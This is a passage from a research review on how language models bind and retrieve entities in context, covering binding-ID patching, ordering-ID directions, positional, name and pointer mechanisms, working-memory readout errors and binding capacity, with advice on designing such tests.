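| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original pairs, as predicted. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97 percent or higher.

The tags also work across tasks. In texts with three people, tags estimated from "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for the task's own tags and 33 percent for guessing. Tags from a task about colored shapes gave 71 percent. Mixtures of tags also worked if they were far enough apart, but LLaMA-13B could no longer distinguish the two pairs when their tags were nearly the same.

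On a multiple-choice task, the model Tulu-13B seemed to store each option's letter at the option's last tokens instead of using tags. Replacing only those tokens' vectors with ones from a text where the letters were swapped changed nearly all of the model's answers.

These experiments rule out token number as the main key for the tagged tasks, but they don't show what the tags represent. LLaMA computed the tags before the researchers moved anything, so the tag on Thailand could just record that it came second.

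### Editing a place in the order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence that the tags record order. Their texts list seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and end with a prompt like "Box Z contains the". They collected Llama2-7B's vectors at the box's name in the prompt and looked for the directions in which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers, one of these directions followed the order of the boxes. Dai and colleagues call the information it carries an ordering ID.

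They then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. If the direction encodes order, one step should retrieve the second object, two steps the third, and so on. One of their examples came out as follows:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in that place | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

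The answers follow the list except at step 3, where the model repeats "map" and skips "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can end in the same range or skip the next one. The edit changes which place the model looks for, whereas Feng and Steinhardt changed the tags on the stored items.

Dai and colleagues used two controls to separate order from token number. They added filler words at the start of the text, which shifted every token number, but the value along the direction hardly changed. The filler left the distances between tokens the same, so they also repeated a dummy statement to put boxes from different places in the order at the same token number. The direction still separated the boxes by order.

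The signal followed order almost as well in texts that mention objects and boxes without saying that one is in the other, such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". It therefore mostly records order of mention, and the model must use other information to determine whether two items belong together. In papers that describe a model retrieving items by position, "position" usually means this order among groups, not the token number.

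By 2026 this account had become common, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes an order signal as the typical way language models solve such tasks. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) measured the signal in three models using lists of four facts. Directions estimated from some sets of words captured nearly as much of the change between questions in new texts as the best possible three dimensions, which captured 41 to 70 percent of it. Random subspaces captured 0.1 percent. This result is more informative than finding a three-dimensional subspace, because differences between four places can never span more than three dimensions. In longer lists, the places crowded together.

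Order may not be the only index when each item has several properties. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace that indexes both the entity and the relation. The subspace kept its overall structure when the researchers removed or shuffled the attributes of other entities.

### Prompts that make the mechanisms disagree

Feng and Steinhardt's texts had only two or three pairs. With two pairs there are only two possible answers, so at least two of the three mechanisms must predict the same one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used longer lists and designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer:

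- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Alternative: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They ran the model on both prompts and patched the last token's vector from the alternative into the original. The patched vector carries whatever the model would have used to find Ann's food, but the model now has to use it on the original list.

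| If the model searches by | The patched vector specifies | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The second group | jam |
| Name | Ann | ale |
| Pointer | The token "pie" | pie |
| None of these (the patch has no effect) | | tea |

If the model has already retrieved its answer, the patch copies "pie" across, which would look like the effect of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore patched at the last layer before retrieval. To check that the vector held a pointer there, they changed the alternative prompt so that Ann loves cod, a food missing from the original list. A copied answer would make the model say "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would have no target in the original list. The model didn't say "cod" when they patched at the chosen layer, but it did when they patched one layer later.

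Blocking attention gave further evidence of a pointer. When the answer came first in its group, blocking the queried word's attention to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6 percent, because attention could no longer bring the pointer to the question. When the answer came second, the model still answered 90 percent of the questions correctly even when the queried word could not attend to any listed item, because a search by name needs only the name in the question.

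### From three groups to twenty

The study tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. One task was about objects in boxes, and the other was about musicians, their instruments and their styles. The study also tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on eight other tasks, including one about Python dictionaries.

With 20 groups, position determined the answer almost completely when the patched vector specified the first or last group. When the vector specified a middle group, position accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers in Gemma-2-2B. Many of the other answers came from groups near the specified one, so the model had kept the approximate position. Linear probes also separated the first and last groups easily, while the middle groups overlapped.

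The name and the pointer had more influence in the middle of the list, and which one dominated depended on where the answer stood within its group. The pointer dominated when the answer came first, as in "Who loves jam?", and the name dominated when the answer came last. When each group had three items and the answer was the middle one, both contributed.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test with every list length from 3 to 20. As the list grew, place became less reliable in the middle. Longer lists also make longer texts, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences until all the texts had the same length. The results barely changed, which suggests that the number of groups is the main cause.

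When the filler was increased to 10,000 tokens, the name lost influence, and information about position nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except in the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of long documents.

A model can answer well on a long list even if its positional mechanism is too imprecise to identify the item alone. The patch makes the mechanisms conflict, but in an unpatched text they agree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with the dominant one of the other two, Gemma-2-2B consistently chose the item that both specified.

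### How well a combined model predicts the answers

To test whether the three mechanisms together explain the patched answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\} .$$

Place, name and pointer specify the groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, respectively. Name and pointer each raise the score of exactly one group. Place raises the scores along a bell curve, whose width $\sigma$ can change along the list. With a width of 0.5, a neighbouring group gets 14 percent of the boost at the center of the curve, but with a width of 3 it gets 95 percent, so the two groups' scores from place are almost the same.

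For 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. The data covered all 8,000 combinations of the three groups, with 150 patched runs for each. The researchers fitted the formula on 70 percent of the combinations and kept half of the rest for testing. They scored agreement between predicted and actual probabilities from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. For Gemma-2-2B on the music task, the scores depended on whether the answer was the first, second or third item in its group:

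| Prediction from | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with an exact place | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Place and pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Place and name | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Name and pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred place only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact place only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chances for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

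A formula that uses only an exact place does worse on average than one that gives every group an equal chance, because it puts all the probability on one group and is often wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the exact-place account the prevailing view and contrast its average of 0.44 with 0.95 for their full formula. Allowing the place to be blurred closes much of that gap, raising the average to 0.76, and adding the name and pointer closes the rest. Results for Qwen2.5-7B on the same task were similar, averaging 0.93 for the full formula and 0.55 for an exact place.

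The score of 0.95 measures agreement between probabilities averaged over many patched runs, not the percentage of individual answers that the formula predicts. The test used the same task and list length as the fitting. The formula describes which item the model retrieves but doesn't identify the heads that retrieve it.

### Finding an item and reading it

A model can also find the right token and still answer wrongly. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the N-back task, in which the model reads a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter $N$ places earlier. When models missed a true match, their most important heads had usually attended to the right letter. Attention was elsewhere in only 16 percent of misses for $N = 2$, and in 7 to 8 percent for $N = 3$ and 4.

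Sharpening the attention of the top heads raised sensitivity (a measure of how well the answers separate matches from non-matches) by a median of only 0.05. Weakening the identity of all the other earlier letters raised it by 0.60. Gong concludes that the models locate the letter but misread it because other letters interfere.

The evidence for interference is strong, but the evidence that the heads can find a given place is weaker. They seem to attend to a matching letter, which on a true match is in the right place. When there was no match, they attended to the right place only about 25 percent of the time. When the same letter was one place too early or too late, they usually attended to that letter. A probe could almost perfectly separate true matches from these near misses, so the models did compute the distance, but their answers made little use of it.

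Lists of pairs show a similar gap. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs, each assigning a task to an entity. When the models answered incorrectly, a probe at the end of the question still recovered the right task about 32 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. When they kept the list fixed as a control and asked about each entity in turn, the probe's answer tended to change with the question, so it wasn't just picking up the most recent task.

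In a version with six pairs, steering each model towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, although it also made 3 to 36 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. But in about two thirds of the failures on eight pairs, the probe was also wrong, and in those cases the models may have failed to find the right item.

### Varying the number of items and the queried place

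Testing a model on a short list can fail to reveal that its mechanism is unreliable, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the model records a group's place as a point on a line from 0 for the first group to 1 for the last. It reads the point back with a typical error of 0.1, following a bell curve, and picks the group nearest to the value it reads.

| Groups in the list | Correct at the ends | Correct in between |
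|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over 99.99% | |
| 3 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 7 | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | 60% | 21% |

The mechanism is equally noisy in every row, but with two or three groups it looks exact. The first and last places do better because they have a neighbour on only one side. The error of 0.1 is arbitrary, so the 21 percent shouldn't be read as an explanation of the result for Gemma-2-2B. In the real models, the first and last places did much better than this calculation predicts, which suggests the models record them more distinctly.

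A test of how a model retrieves items should therefore vary several things:

1. Start with at least four groups, so that place, name, pointer and an ineffective patch can all predict different answers. Then increase the number to 10 and 20.
2. Ask about every place at each list length, and report the results for each place separately. When patching, vary the place that the patched vector specifies as well.
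3. Ask in both directions ("What does Tim love?" and "Who loves jam?"), because the answer's place within its group affects whether the model relies on the name or the pointer.
4. Pad shorter lists to the length of the longest. Separately, keep the number of groups fixed and add filler, both before the list and between groups.
5. Record which wrong item the model chooses. Errors that cluster around the right group suggest a blurred place.
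6. Measure accuracy without patching too, since the mechanisms may compensate for each other.

A tester can also give familiar words unfamiliar roles to check whether a model relies on a statistical shortcut. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, the models handled new examples well, but replacing the internal vector for one role with that for the other changed only 5 percent of their answers. With 500 or more tokens, the same replacement changed nearly all of them. The models with the small vocabulary had apparently found a shortcut. When the researchers trained such models on data in which some tokens always had the same role, and then reversed those roles, the models failed.

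Researchers should also plot unpatched accuracy against list length. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) looked for the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. This number ranged from 3 to 24 across 29 open models, and 24 was the longest list tested. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters all reached the halfway point between 3 and 6 pairs, so a test with two pairs would have missed this drop in all five.

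The exact limit depends on the set-up. OPT-1.3B reached the halfway point at 10 pairs in this test and at about 38 in a second test by the same researchers. Two models with the same halfway point can differ on short lists if recall falls more steeply in one of them. If an application needs 95 percent accuracy, the tester should report the longest list on which the model reaches that accuracy at every queried position.
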